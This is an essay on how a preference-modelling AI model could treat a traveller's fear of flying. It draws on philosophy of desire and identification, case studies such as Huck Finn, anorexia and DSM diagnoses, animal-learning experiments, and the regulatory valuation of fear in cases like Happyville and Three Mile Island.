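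In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) calls this inverse akrasia, doing the right thing against one's best judgement. She accepts that Huck would deserve no praise if some blind mechanism had stopped him, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. On the reading she prefers, Huck has spent weeks talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. He is reluctant to betray Jim largely because Jim is a person, which is a good moral reason even though Huck doesn't recognise it as one. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses the wider position that people's true values are the ones their conduct expresses, whether or not they endorse those values or even know about them.

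If Arpaly is right, an assistant that left out whatever Huck disowned would have helped him report Jim. Watson's version of the view seems to give the same result, because in a calm moment Huck would have listed respect for property among his principles, but not Jim's freedom.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that the end of the novel doesn't fit this reading. After Jim is recaptured, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks staging an escape like the ones in adventure stories. They hide a piece of a candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck raises practical objections to some of Tom's plans but shows no concern for Jim. Clarke concludes that Huck probably never saw Jim as a person, and that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions.

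Clarke's evidence weakens the case for calling Huck a good boy with mistaken opinions, but it does less to help the view that disowned motives don't count. Huck's reluctance might have been a real attachment to Jim, even if it was too shallow to protect Jim later. And conscious deliberation led Huck to decide that he should turn Jim in. A defender of the view could reply that better deliberation would have led Huck to endorse his reluctance. That is plausible, but the modeller would then be relying on what Huck would want after ideal reflection, as Brandt did, instead of on what he actually disowns.

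The American Psychiatric Association once based a diagnosis on whether patients disowned their desires. In 1973 it removed homosexuality as such from its manual and replaced it with sexual orientation disturbance. *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* describes this as a compromise between people who thought homosexuality was always a disorder and people who thought it was a normal variant. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, reviews the competing theories behind the decision. The manual's third edition, *DSM-III Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (1980), introduced ego-dystonic homosexuality. To receive this diagnosis, patients had to want more heterosexual arousal and state explicitly that their homosexual arousal was unwanted and a persistent source of distress. Two men with the same desires could therefore receive different diagnoses if only one of them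 accepted those desires.

The diagnosis lasted seven years. The psychiatrists dropped it from their manual in 1987, according to the APA Foundation's *History of DSM and Homosexuality*. The same year, the American Psychological Association, a separate body, passed a resolution urging its members not to use it (Fox, 1988, *Proceedings of the American Psychological Association, Incorporated, for the year 1987*). ICD-10, the World Health Organization's 1990 classification, still included a similar category for people whose sexual preference "is not in doubt" but who wish it were different. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* recommended removing it from the next edition.

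Such a diagnosis can go wrong because people may disown a desire because others have taught them to. *Sexual orientation and gender identity* links the higher rates of distress among lesbian, gay and bisexual people to discrimination and their position as a minority. A man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality might sincerely want to be rid of his homosexual desires, and a modeller who followed that wish would be recording those people's opinion as his own. Watson gives a similar example of a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Watson uses him to show that people can be estranged from a lasting desire, and does not say that the man is right to be.

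But a modeller can't assume that the desire is authentic and the objection is not. In Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe considers a religious man named Pierpont who had fought his attraction to men. One observer might think Pierpont's religion kept him from expressing who he really was, and another might think his attraction did. Pierpont later accepted his attraction, which supports the first view, but a man who kept his faith and remained content would have supported the second.

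The traveller's case is easier than Pierpont's in one respect. She would have a reason to disown her fear even if nobody else minded it, because it leaves her less time with her sister. If she disowned it mainly because her colleagues laughed at her for taking trains, her assistant should give that wish much less weight.

### When people endorse a symptom

Anorexia nervosa raises the opposite problem. It usually involves an intense fear of gaining weight, but some patients want to be moved by that fear. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and some of their parents, and published their findings in 2003 and, with another colleague, in 2006. The patients generally did well on a standard test of the ability to make treatment decisions, which covers understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice. But some said that being thin had mattered more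 to them than the risk of dying, although they had not wanted to die.

The patients differed in how they saw the illness. One described two people inside her, the anorexia and the real her, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict might. When an interviewer asked another about making the anorexia vanish with a magic wand, she felt she couldn't accept because it had become part of her. On the view that only disowned fears should be left out, a modeller should ignore the first patient's fear of gaining weight and respect the second's, although the second patient may be in just as much danger.

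Tan and her colleagues suggested that some of these patients had pathological values, which come from the mental disorder rather than the person. A patient with such values might understand everything her doctors told her, reason well about it, and still not be competent to refuse treatment. A study of ten young patients can't show how common this is, but it casts doubt on the idea that endorsing a fear always makes it one's own.

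The philosopher Demian Whiting objected in 2009 that a value which comes from an illness doesn't in itself stop anyone from making decisions. It may do so by distorting what the patient understands or how she weighs it, but tests of capacity already cover those abilities. Doctors might also call a value pathological because they disapprove of it, which the judges in Re MB tried to prevent. Tan and her colleagues could answer that they look at where a value comes from, not at whether it is sensible. But origin alone seems too broad a test. Someone who nearly dies of a heart attack, becomes depressed and recovers may care less about money for the rest of his life, and few people would want a doctor to correct that.

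A defender of Frankfurt or Watson could say that the second patient hasn't really endorsed the fear, because starvation and anxiety have affected her judgement. Watson does allow that a desire can temporarily colour a person's evaluations, so that they praise what they want only while they want it and later regret having been influenced. This describes a drunk man well, but it fits anorexia less well because the illness can last for years and the patient may never be calm enough to disown her fear. The modeller could wait to hear what she thinks after recovery, but by then treatment may have changed her values as well as restored her judgement.

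### Why trust the higher attitude?

These cases suggest that a wish about a desire can be as mistaken, or as foreign to the person, as the desire itself. Watson had already made this point against Frankfurt in general terms. When two desires conflict, Frankfurt gives special status to the one that the person has the higher-order volition about. But a second-order volition is itself just a desire, so including it adds another desire to the conflict without explaining why any of them represents the person. The traveller might want not to be moved by her fear, and also not to be moved by what she suspects is vanity about her courage. If a third-order wish is needed to settle that, a fourth may be needed to support the third, and so on without end.

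Frankfurt foresaw the regress. He argued that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders of desire, leaving no further question. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work can dismiss the question of whether he wants to want this. Watson thought this answer arbitrary, because refusing to ask further doesn't show that one has stopped in the right place. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

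Frankfurt tried to repair the account first by describing identification as a decision, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* explains, and later by appealing to satisfaction, which is roughly having no inclination to change how one's desires are arranged. Satisfaction stops the regress because it isn't another desire that needs support. Peeters agrees that both repairs stop the regress, but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for calling someone a person. A modeller doesn't need a theory of persons, but has a related problem, because people can be satisfied for poor reasons. After thirty years of taking trains, the traveller might stop minding her fear, and it would then count fully because she had given up on losing it.

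Watson's own solution doesn't rely on orders of desire. He thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. The traveller judges that flying to visit her sister is worthwhile, and because of that judgement she wants her fear not to stop her. Her judgements together form her standpoint on the world. She can reject any one of them only by relying on others, so she can't reject them all at once. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives another reason to doubt that the orders are fundamental, which is that people also identify with beliefs. If a frightened passenger rejects the thought that the wing is about to break, she does so because the evidence is against it, not because she would prefer to think something else.

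This is probably the best reply to the regress, but it doesn't deal with Huck or the second anorexia patient, because in both cases the mistake seems to lie in the person's standpoint. Watson accepts that a person may have more than one standpoint, and thinks a severely divided person may in effect have none. According to the MIT notes, he later doubted whether people who do what they don't think best are always acting on something foreign to themselves.

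Other philosophers look at how the higher attitude arose. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts structural accounts such as Frankfurt's with procedural ones, which it says Dworkin, Christman and Mele defend. A procedural account could disregard a man's rejection of his own sexuality if he was intimidated into it. But the modeller would need to know which ways of acquiring an attitude are acceptable, and can't use the man's wishes to decide that without restarting the regress.

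Armstrong's procedure avoids an endless series of meta-preferences because it uses only the ones a person has, and each may refer only to preferences below it. He leaves open what to do about preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple wishes, including this one. Since higher attitudes don't automatically win, a mistaken one does less damage than it would under Frankfurt's account. Huck's affection for Jim would keep some of its weight, and would still prevail if it was strong enough. The modeller still has to choose how far a meta-preference can reduce a weight, and the procedure gives no basis for choosing a 60% reduction over a 20% one.

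### What the assistant should do for the traveller

If the traveller says, year after year and when calm, that she wishes the fear didn't keep her from flying, her assistant should stop treating her train tickets as evidence that she prefers trains. It should show her the job offer, offer her the pill if there is one, and help her board if she decides to fly. If a man has the same symptoms but is content not to fly, his assistant should get him his train tickets and not suggest treatment.

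If there is no pill, the assistant needs to find out what she disowns. She may disown the fear's power over her decisions but not her wish to avoid two hours of terror. Suppose that, of the 580 euros she gives up to avoid each flight, 100 reflect an aversion to aeroplanes that she would feel even if she slept calmly throughout, and 480 reflect the terror. She disowns the aversion, so the assistant can leave out the 100 euros. She would still give up 5,760 euros to avoid the terror of twelve flights, which is more than the 5,000 she would gain from the job, so the assistant should advise her to decline it.

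## The view that a fear is ignored if it comes from the wrong kind of mental process

People can be wrong about themselves, so a modeller might not want to rely on what the traveller says about her fear, and could instead look at how her mind produces the avoidance. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now often a hotel. This doesn't suggest that hatchlings value hotels, because they probably have no idea where they are going. If a similar process makes the traveller turn back at the gate, her turning back may not express a preference either.

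On this view, a response belongs in a preference model only if it comes from a mental system that represents outcomes and pursues them. Like Armstrong's method, this approach uses evidence about the mind as well as a record of choices, and rests on a normative assumption.

### Planning, habit and reflex

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser (2012) suggested this criterion while discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Muehlhauser drew on a neuroscience theory that three systems contribute to each choice.

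The goal-directed system uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead, and favours the action with the best outcome. The habit system stores how well an action has worked in the past, but not why. Muehlhauser quotes an example in which an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese. If someone then poisons the cheese, an animal acting from habit keeps pressing, because the habit system has stored nothing about cheese. The Pavlovian system makes a person or animal automatically approach things associated with reward and withdraw from things associated with harm, even when doing so doesn't help.

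Muehlhauser thought he might, on reflection, accept a refined version of the goal-directed system's preferences as his values. He would reject the outputs of the other two systems, which he called "dumb systems" that evolved because they need little computation. He offered this tentatively, and said it was too early to tell whether the neuroscience would be useful.

### Chicks that chased their food away

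Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway containing a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. For the others, it moved twice as far as they did. If one of these chicks moved 10 centimetres towards the food, the gap grew by 10 centimetres, and if it moved 10 centimetres away, the gap shrank by 10 centimetres.

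Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. The chicks that only had to walk further succeeded on 94% to 99% of trials. Those that had to walk away from the food succeeded on 35% of trials if only the cup moved and 22% if everything they could see moved with it. Some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the machine off on the last day, the same chicks reached the food on at least 97% of trials.

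An observer who knew only how far each chick ended up from the cup might infer that half of them disliked food. One chick learned to reach the cup by sidestepping along the runway with its head up, looking at the wall, and stopping when a piece of glitter tape above the cup came into line. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head too early and saw the cup, it started chasing the cup again. Another chick came closer to having a phobia. After the moving cup hit it several times, it became afraid of the cup, but it couldn't get away because the cup followed at twice the chick's speed.

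Later researchers often cite the chicks' behavior as an example of Pavlovian approach, but Hershberger explained it differently. He argued that an animal selects what it wants to see, such as food getting larger, and its muscles automatically correct any difference between what it sees and what it wants to see. In this runway, each correction made the difference bigger. On his account, a running chick was pursuing an outcome by a method it couldn't reverse, so its running might pass the criterion. Both explanations imply that the chicks wanted the food but used the wrong method to get it.

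### When a reflex competes with a goal

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a mathematical model of such conflicts. They started from an experiment with pigeons, which will peck at a key that lights up just before food arrives, even though the food comes whether they peck or not. In another version, the experimenters withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked. The pigeons pecked less often but didn't stop, so they lost food they could have had by not pecking.

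In the model, the pigeon learns that not pecking is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. It also has a Pavlovian urge to peck, which grows with v, the average amount of food it expects when the key lights up. The weight ω, from 0 to 1, is the influence of this urge on the choice, and μ is how closely choices follow the resulting scores. Once the pigeon has learned the values, the probability that it doesn't peck is

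p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[(1 − ω) − ωv])).

The pigeon gets food exactly when it doesn't peck, so v settles at p. With μ = 5, a pigeon without the urge to peck holds back 99% of the time. A pigeon with ω = 0.2 holds back about 95% of the time, and one with ω = 0.8 only about 38%. A program that assumed the last pigeon was rational would infer that it would rather peck than eat, although the pigeon has learned to assign a higher value to not pecking.

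Dayan and colleagues' model gives both systems the same goals, but the Pavlovian system has only a few rigid responses, mostly approach and withdrawal. If people work the same way, a modeller who ignores someone's Pavlovian responses doesn't lose any of that person's values. The responses are also usually helpful. Dayan and colleagues would normally expect ω to be fairly high, because evolution has had a long time to shape these responses.

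The model offers another explanation of why the traveller might book a flight and then turn back. She may value the visit just as much at the gate as she did at home, but withdraw because the aeroplane is now in front of her. Evans and colleagues would instead put the reversal down to impatience. Dayan and colleagues cite an old observation about dogs that see food behind a curved fence. A dog released far from the fence runs round it to the food, but one released close to it runs straight at the food and gets stuck, though it presumably wants the food just as much.

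Evidence for this kind of conflict is weaker for fear than for food. Animals almost always approach food, so an experimenter can easily arrange for approach to backfire. A threatened animal may withdraw, freeze or attack, which makes it harder to design the equivalent experiment. Dayan and colleagues mention a report that squirrel monkeys bit a restraining leash more when punished for biting it, but they knew of few other studies that put the two systems in conflict.

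### Defensive reactions and the feeling of fear

Someone facing a threat may freeze or run. Their heart races, and they usually feel afraid. Neuroscientists have often attributed all of this to a single fear circuit centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, argue that two sets of circuits produce these responses. Defensive circuits, mostly below the cortex, control behaviour and bodily changes and largely operate without awareness. The conscious feeling of fear depends on cortical circuits that people also use for attention and working memory. Defensive circuits contribute to that feeling only indirectly, for instance by arousing the body.

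They give four kinds of evidence. How afraid people say they are doesn't correlate well with how they behave or how their bodies respond. Patients with damage to the amygdala can still feel fear and panic. Threatening pictures shown too briefly to notice can activate the amygdala and cause physical responses in viewers who report no fear. And some patients who have lost conscious sight in part of their visual field react physically to threats there without feeling afraid.

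If this is right, the criterion treats different parts of the traveller's phobia differently. A modeller would leave out her freezing in the boarding queue, because it is a defensive reaction. But she can also foresee the terror from home and plan to avoid it. LeDoux and Pine class avoidance as an action and freezing as a reaction, and describe a separate brain pathway for avoidance. If she compares fares three weeks ahead and chooses the train to spare herself two hours of terror, she is pursuing an outcome that she has represented accurately. So the model may still include much of what phobic people do, even though the criterion seems to be made for phobias.

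The separation also complicates the imaginary pill. LeDoux and Pine point out that drugs which make rodents less cautious don't reliably make people feel less afraid. One pill might let the traveller board while feeling as terrified as ever, and another might calm her but leave her liable to freeze, so she would probably want to know which kind she was taking.

Not all neuroscientists accept that there are two sets of circuits. Jaak Panksepp held that a single system below the cortex produces both the feeling and the behaviour. LeDoux and Pine say that the real circuitry is much more complex than their label suggests. A modeller who relied on their division would make the model of the traveller's preferences depend on an unsettled question about the brain.

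### Addiction and cue-triggered choice

Economists have used a similar idea to decide which of an addict's choices to count. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts often take drugs by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this and try to manage it. An addict in a cold state weighs everything that matters to them, including the chance that a cue will put them in a hot state, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. The economist counts only the choices made in the cold state.

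Bernheim and Rangel (2005) summarise the evidence in *From neuroscience to public policy*. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stopped for more than three months. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less often after returning home than other young male addicts, plausibly because they met fewer reminders. Some addicts check into locked clinics because they expect to crave the drug and don't want to be able to get it. Successful therapies often teach people to avoid cues or direct their attention elsewhere, without giving them new information.

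Bernheim and Rangel describe a fast forecasting mechanism that learns which actions lead to reward in the short term. People may experience it as gut feelings. It often produces good choices, and people with damage to it have trouble with even simple decisions. Addictive drugs act on the mechanism directly and make it malfunction. So under this narrower criterion, a modeller discards a response because the process behind it has malfunctioned, not because it is automatic.

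A phobia is less clearly a malfunction in this sense. The traveller's gut feeling is that boarding will be terrifying, and it will be. Another passenger may have a gut feeling that the aeroplane will crash. Her forecast is wrong, but she may have learned it in the ordinary way, from one violent storm when she was eight, with no drug interfering. To call this a malfunction, the modeller needs some standard for what she should have learned from that storm.

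### What kind of state is a recalcitrant fear?

Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum both held that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person. On that account, the traveller who fears flying but believes it is safe judges it to be both dangerous and safe. This makes her more confused than she seems. Most people who sincerely assert a contradiction drop one of the claims when someone points it out, but she is still afraid after hearing the accident figures many times.

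Other philosophers, including Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet, compare emotions to perceptions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, flying can seem dangerous to someone who knows it isn't, without her contradicting herself.

Michael Brady objected in 2007 that this account makes the fearful flyer seem too reasonable. Nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, but a phobia does seem irrational, even to the person who has it. Brady's explanation is that fear captures attention and inclines people to look for reasons to support it. A frightened passenger who listens to every change in the engine noise is putting effort into a question she believes she has already answered. Tappolet replied that people can retrain their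 emotions to some extent but can do little about how the lines look, so it makes sense to hold people's fears to a higher standard than their eyesight.

Tamar Gendler introduced another possibility, alief, in 2008. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble when they look down. Gendler described an alief as an image, a feeling and a readiness to act that a situation triggers together by association. The visitors' alief is roughly that they are very high up, this is frightening, and they should get off. Evidence doesn't change an alief the way it changes a belief. Aliefs resemble the Pavlovian responses of the pigeons, although Gendler's category also includes habits.

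| What the traveller's fear is | What it tells a modeller about her values |
|---|---|
| A judgement that flying is dangerous | She values her life and safety, and the modeller should correct the judgement like any other false belief |
| An appearance of danger | The same, and once she knows that the appearance is misleading it gives no further reason to avoid flying |
| A hold on her attention that she can't shake off | Little about flying, although she may well want her attention back |
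| An alief | Little by itself, because it may have formed through an accidental association |

None of these accounts makes the fear good evidence that she values staying on the ground for its own sake. But they don't show which fears to ignore in general, because the fear of fire can also be a perception of danger or an alief, and people want to keep it. Gendler accepted that aliefs can agree with a person's beliefs, and thought people could sometimes cultivate ones that do.

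Carruthers, in *On Valence*, compares two theories of why some mental states, such as fear, feel bad. On one, the bad feeling is a command directed at the experience, something like "less of this!" On the other, which he prefers, it represents something as having adaptive disvalue (roughly, being bad for survival or reproduction). If he is right, the traveller's terror represents flying as harmful, which can be false. Even a true representation of this kind needn't match her values. For example, a couple who have decided not to have children don't value everything that would help them reproduce.

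### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn asked whether a disposition to do something gives a person any reason to do it. He imagined being in an odd state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He wouldn't want to hear music or the news, and he wouldn't mind silence. Quinn thought this state would give him no reason at all to turn on a radio. To have a reason, he would have to see something good about the radio being on.

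If Quinn is right, a modeller shouldn't record a bare urge as even a slight preference. That supports leaving out the pigeon's pecking and a reflex that turns the traveller back at the gate. But the traveller's fear is more than a bare urge. It makes flying seem dangerous, and it feels horrible, which by Watson's argument gives her a reason to be rid of it.

The example also creates a problem for the criterion. Suppose the radio man plans ahead by carrying spare batteries, remembering which neighbours own radios, and taking a detour when a road is closed. He represents an outcome, a radio that is on, and pursues it flexibly, so the criterion would count it among his preferences even though he still sees nothing good about it. His planning seems to show only that he is effective at doing what he is disposed to do.

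### Love, grief and disgust

Yudkowsky was suspicious of Muehlhauser's proposal because it would make the problem so much easier. He imagined somebody announcing afterwards that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Examples of this are easy to find. A father who hears his daughter cry at night may get out of bed before he has thought about any outcome. A widow picks up the phone to tell her husband some news, as she did for forty years. Like the animal that presses for poisoned cheese, she is acting on a habit that no longer fits the facts, but the habit comes from what he meant to her. Many people would refuse to eat human flesh even if it were safe and the donor had agreed, and they might not be able to name a bad outcome they were avoiding.

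One commenter on Muehlhauser's post wrote that the part of the brain that does arithmetic seemed willing to kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that the resistance to doing so felt more like avoiding something unpleasant. The commenter admitted that introspection is weak evidence. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* gives a similar example from economics. It models a person as a hot self and a cold self whose preferences may conflict, and a picture of a starving child arouses the hot self and with it the desire to donate. An economist who counted only the cold self's preferences might have to treat the donation as a mistake.

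Another commenter asked where the goal-directed system gets its goals. It seems to get some of them from Pavlovian learning. Dayan and colleagues describe animals that learn to press a lever to turn on a light that once came with food, even if no food follows. The light has become a goal because the animals associate it with food. The widow may likewise keep her husband's coat and protect it from moths. Her efforts are deliberate and effective, but the coat matters to her because of the man who wore it. A modeller who kept her plans and discarded everything that came from association would struggle to explain why she has those plans.

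The Pavlovian and goal-directed systems may not be so separate. In a 2013 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used rats that had learned to avoid a lever because it signalled an unpleasantly salty liquid. When the researchers made the rats crave salt for the first time, the rats approached the lever at once, before tasting the liquid again. Their Pavlovian response had changed with their needs without new learning, which is supposed to be characteristic of the goal-directed system.

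The best reply is that a model can ignore the reflex and keep the goal behind it. If both systems share the same goals, as they do in Dayan and colleagues' model, then what a person loves should also show in what they do when they have time to think. The father who leaps out of bed also saves for his daughter's education and turns down a job that would take him away from her. A modeller could ignore the leap and still learn that he loves her. The traveller, by contrast, books flights when she is calm and doesn't plan her life around avoiding aeroplanes as an end in itself. A response that a person's plans never support would then be a good candidate for leaving out.

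This reply works well for love and less well for grief. People at a funeral are usually not trying to bring anything about, and no plan could give them back what they have lost. A defender could say that they value grieving, since most would refuse a drug that made them indifferent to the death. That is probably true, but it relies on what people endorse, which the view was supposed to replace with facts about mental processes. Muehlhauser's own version also relies on endorsement. He rejected the habit and Pavlovian systems because he thought people would reject their outputs on reflection, so he would have little reason to exclude any outputs that people wanted to keep.

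The kind of mental process behind a fear is probably better as evidence about what someone values than as a definition of what they value. If a modeller learns that a woman refused to board by reflex, they should be less inclined to record her refusal as a preference, much as they would be if they learned that she had misread the departure board.

### How the assistant should treat the traveller's avoidance

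If the traveller books a flight and then freezes when she sees the aeroplane, her assistant should keep the booking in its model of her preferences and leave out the freezing. It could help her as therapists help addicts manage cues, for example by choosing an airport where passengers board through a covered walkway, or by arranging for a friend to keep her talking in the queue. These measures wouldn't change what she wants to do or give her any new information.

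The train tickets are harder to classify, because she could be buying them out of either planning or habit. A test like the poisoned cheese could help distinguish the two. Suppose an airline offers to let her sleep safely from one terminal to the other. If she has been taking the train to avoid the terror, she no longer has that reason and should at least consider the offer. If she renews her usual ticket without looking at the offer, she is probably acting from habit, and her thirty years of buying tickets are weak evidence of what she would choose now. If she reads the offer carefully and still takes the train, that would suggest she dislikes aeroplanes themselves, and the criterion would count this dislike even if she wished she didn't have it.

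The answer affects what the assistant should advise about the job that requires twelve flights. If she has thought it over and buys train tickets to avoid terror, the assistant should count the full 6,960 euros against the job and advise her to decline, unless she can have the pill. If she buys them from habit, the 580 euros she gives up on each journey doesn't measure anything she values. The assistant would then have to show her the offer and ask how much the flights would matter to her.

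## The view that the distress counts but the fear's verdict does not

The traveller's terror makes two hours of her life miserable, whatever mental process causes it. A modeller could separate the fear's verdict, that flying is dangerous or that she must avoid it, from how bad the fear feels. Some lawyers and economists would ignore the verdict and count the distress, much as they would count a headache. They developed the idea for regulators, who often face a public frightened of something experts consider harmless.

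### Trouble in Happyville

Portney (1992), in *Trouble in Happyville*, asked readers to imagine being the environmental director of a town of 1,000 adults. A natural substance has got into the drinking water, and every resident believes it may explain the town's above-average cancer rate. Each of them is truly willing to pay 1,000 dollars a year to remove it. The director has asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. All ten, including several who work for a group that campaigns against environmental cancer, find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. They can't prove it is harmless, but they would stake their reputations on it. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened.

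Portney first asked whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1,000,000, zero or somewhere in between. Economists usually measure benefits by what people would pay, which gives $1,000,000. Counting only the cancers prevented gives zero.

In his second question, Portney supposed that a factory had put the substance in the water, that the figure of 1,000 dollars came from a state-of-the-art survey, and that someone had sued the polluter. He asked whether a reader who answered "a million" the first time would support a million dollars a year in damages, although the experts still found no danger. It is easier to let people spend their own money on a groundless fear than to make somebody else pay for it. Portney had already tried the first problem on his colleagues at Resources for the Future, a research institute, and found some of their answers surprising, though he didn't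 reveal them.

### The price of a day's fear

In 2004 the American legal scholar Matthew Adler made an argument that supports a number in between. He proposed that government agencies assess fear as well as risk. When agencies compare the costs and benefits of a rule, they already count minor ailments such as coughs and headaches. Adler argued that fear also makes people's lives worse while it lasts, whether or not they have good reason to be afraid. He concluded that an agency should estimate how many days of fear a rule would prevent and multiply them by a standard price, which it could find by asking people what they would pay to avoid such a day.

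The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar calculation for a rule on leaks in medical gloves. A nurse whose glove leaks may need a blood test for infection, and she will worry about the result. The FDA estimated that the worry takes away 1.3% of the value of a day, and it priced a day at 1,022 dollars, or roughly 373,000 dollars a year. The anxiety of one test therefore costs

0.013 × 1,022 ≈ 13 dollars.

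Better gloves mean fewer tests, so the agency could add 13 dollars to the rule's benefits for each test it expected to prevent. It didn't have to decide whether the nurse's worry was in proportion to her chance of infection. But the sum covers only one day, and a nurse who waited ten days for her result would lose 133 dollars' worth of well-being at the same rate.

The Environmental Protection Agency did not put a dollar value on anxiety when it cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10 in 2001. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, cite an estimate that the tighter limit would cost each household 86 cents a year in the largest water districts but 163 dollars in very small ones. At the FDA's rate, sparing one member of the household thirteen days of worry a year would be worth at least the larger sum. An agency that leaves anxiety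 out could therefore reject a rule it would otherwise accept.

A standard price can also give too high a figure. If the residents of Happyville worried as much as the nurse every day for a year, each would lose about $4,850 worth of well-being, nearly five times what any of them would pay to remove the substance. Either they worry on far fewer days than that, or they value a calm day less than the FDA does. The first is quite likely, since the psychologist Paul Slovic pointed out to Zeckhauser and Sunstein that people can't stay afraid for long. A resident may sincerely call the water dangerous and still not feel distressed each time she fills a kettle. Adler's method requires a count of the days on which people feel afraid, which can't be inferred from their opinions about the danger.

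The comparison with headaches also has limits, because people sometimes pay to be frightened, as on a fairground ride. Adler's surveys could account for the riders, who would offer nothing to avoid the fear. Grief is a harder case, because a widow may not want to be rid of it however much it hurts.

### Why a director who trusts the experts may clean the water

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two benevolent directors deciding whether to clean a town's water. A populist director maximises the town's welfare as measured using the residents' own pessimistic beliefs, so he has a clear reason to clean it. A paternalistic director uses his own beliefs, which are those of the experts. Salanié and Treich found that he may also clean the water, even though those beliefs alone give him no reason to, because he must account for how the residents respond to what he does.

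A resident who thinks the tap water causes cancer will probably avoid it, and she may buy bottled water, drive to a spring or drink less than is good for her. If a treatment plant would bring her back to the tap, the paternalist can count the money, time and health she would save, even though the danger isn't real. Suppose the 1,000 dollars that each resident would pay is divided as in the table, and that a third director shares the experts' beliefs but also counts distress.

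| What a resident would pay for | Dollars a year | Populist counts | Paternalist counts | Third director counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No longer needing bottled water | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Relief from worry | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Escape from a cancer risk that doesn't exist | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |

If the plant costs 500 dollars a year for each resident, all three directors build it. At 650 dollars the paternalist refuses and the other two build it, and at 800 only the populist builds it. In this example, most of what the third director counts is the cost of avoiding the tap rather than the distress itself.

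A judge who reasoned like the third director would answer Portney's second question by valuing the residents' losses at $700,000 a year. She would still have to decide how much of that the polluter should pay, because the residents' fear comes partly from their distrust of officials, which the polluter may have done nothing to cause.

All these benefits depend on the residents trusting the plant. If they thought the officials were lying about the treatment too, they would go on worrying and buying bottled water. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ*, suggest that authorities may lack the credibility to bring people to agree about risks, and treat such disagreement as a basic feature of risks that policymakers have to deal with.

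### Three Mile Island

American judges had faced a real version of the problem nine years before Portney's article. On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended that pregnant women and small children leave the area, and many residents stayed away for several days. A local association, People Against Nuclear Energy, later argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would cause residents severe psychological harm and damage their communities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to hear evidence on this.

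The association relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to report on the environmental effects of their major actions. A federal appeals court sided with the residents, ruling that psychological health deserves the same recognition as other aspects of health (*People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1982). The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983).

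The justices accepted that the Act covers health, which may include psychological health. But they held that it covers only harms with a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Restarting the reactor would warm the river and add to the local fog, and the Commission had considered both. But the risk of an accident has not yet changed anything physical, and it distresses people only once they perceive it. The justices thought this made the causal chain too long. They compared the residents with anxious relatives elsewhere in the country, whose distress would be too remote for the Commission to study.

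The justices were also concerned that agencies would have to spend heavily on psychiatric expertise they didn't otherwise need, and might then neglect the physical environment. Agencies would find it extremely difficult to distinguish psychological harm from the distress of people who simply opposed a policy, and the justices thought such opposition belonged in politics. The severity of the harm made no difference to them. Justice Brennan agreed with the result but stressed that the Act does cover psychological injuries, and contrasted a perceived risk with the direct effect of a physical change on people's senses. On that distinction, an agency might have to consider the sleep that neighbours lose to a plant's noise, but not the sleep they lose thinking about a meltdown.

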